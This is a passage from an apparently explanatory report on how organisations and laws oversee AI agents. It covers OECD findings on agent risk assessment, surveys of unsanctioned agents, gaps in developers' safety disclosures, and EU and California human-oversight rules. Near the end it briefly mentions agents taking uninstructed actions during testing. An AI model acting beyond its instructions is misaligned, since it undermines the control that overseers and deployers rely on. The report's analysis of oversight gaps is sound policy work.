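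Twenty of those 26 (77%) describe specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explain how their risk management covers agents over a system's life. Only eight (31%) describe assessing the whole system, including the model and the tools, data, memory and workflows that the agent connects to. One very small company examines what each AI tool could do without human action, so the approach doesn't require a large staff.

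The 31% figure is more worrying, because the table above depends heavily on what surrounds the model. An assessment of the invoice agent's model alone wouldn't have covered the supplier list, the batch approval or the clerk. The figures count only what organisations chose to report, so some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without mentioning it. But organisations that volunteer for a public reporting scheme are probably more careful than most.

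*Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on separate OECD interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. Many let an agent work alone up to a set checkpoint, where a person reviews or approves the next step, and they mostly choose tasks whose results people can verify and whose errors are limited or reversible. These precautions are sensible but limited. The invoice agent also had a checkpoint and checkable results, and the company could probably have recovered a wrong payment that it noticed in time.

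Other organisations don't know which agents they have, and they can't assign an owner, set approval points or keep logs for an agent they don't know about. FutureCIO (2026) reports an AvePoint survey in which 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for the activity of agents that staff use without permission. The share that couldn't tell whether employees use unsanctioned AI tools of any kind rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. AvePoint has an interest in alarming figures, since its chief executive argues that companies need more visibility and control over AI, but the finding is plausible.

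### What developers disclose

Deployers depend on developers for much of their information. The latest AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, classes 13 of its 30 agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and its website names only four that disclose any safety evaluation of the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers of 25 of the 30 publish no internal safety test results, and 23 have no data from outside testers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

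These numbers look far worse than the OECD's, but they measure something stricter. A company can truthfully report to the OECD that it has a practice for identifying agent risks without publishing any of the results. The published results matter more to a deployer choosing between two agents, because a description of a practice doesn't show how the agent performed.

The *2025 AI Agent Index* also found that most of the agents it covers don't disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. Most of the market therefore lacks the simplest form of identifier, which would be the easiest way to measure how widely companies use agents for hiring or pricing. The index found that browser agents offer limited opportunity to intervene mid-task, so a user who notices a mistake may be unable to stop the agent before it finishes.

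Nearly all the indexed agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so one flaw could affect a large part of the market. But the three developers could also supply identifiers or spot patterns across a great many deployments, if they chose to or a regulator required it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit duty of human oversight. It applies to high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit decisions, education and parts of critical infrastructure. Glassman notes that most of the obligations for these systems now apply from December 2027. Under Article 14, developers must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The article also mentions the tendency to rely on the output too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary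 competence, training and authority.

The Act divides other duties in a similar way. Mayer Brown writes that a developer may have to test the agent, document it and supply instructions, while a deployer decides how to use it, follows the instructions and informs the people affected. The law firm describes a similar division in Colorado's act on automated decisions.

California's rules on automated decision-making apply to covered businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans, housing or health care. Businesses must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Human involvement counts only if the person can interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority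 to change the decision. A recruiter who approves an agent's rejections without reviewing them wouldn't meet that test, so the rules would still apply.

Both laws therefore address overreliance, but only in decisions that the lawmakers considered important. They cover a hiring agent but not the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is neither a high-risk use in the EU nor a significant decision about a person in California. Most office agents probably fall outside both laws too, as would most cases of the overreliance described earlier in software companies.

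The duties only partly address slow harms. The EU requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which is shorter than the invoice fraud lasted and far shorter than the 15 years a single company would need to detect the two-point hiring gap. Developers must also keep collecting data on how their high-risk systems perform in use, which could let one developer find a bias that none of its customers could detect. But nobody has to combine that data with a rival's, so a bias shared by several developers' models could still go unnoticed.

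Some risks fall almost entirely outside these oversight duties. Neither law requires anyone to pool hiring figures by age and occupation, so measuring the effect of agents on junior jobs depends on economists with access to payroll data. Pricing agents that settle on high prices without communicating aren't classed as high-risk systems, and competition law generally forbids agreements on price, not high prices themselves. Neither law identifies an owner for a sub-agent that one company's agent starts on another company's system. Criminals who run their own agents won't comply with the duty to assign a trained supervisor.

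Uninstructed actions during testing are an intermediate case. The October practices address them most directly, but these practices are voluntary. In a comparison described by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University found binding duties to manage the risks of very capable models under California law and the EU's Act, but only a voluntary process at US federal level. According to the National Law Review article, the October practices are likely to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably. If so, a developer that ignores them could still have to defend that choice in court, but only after an agent has caused enough damage for someone to sue.
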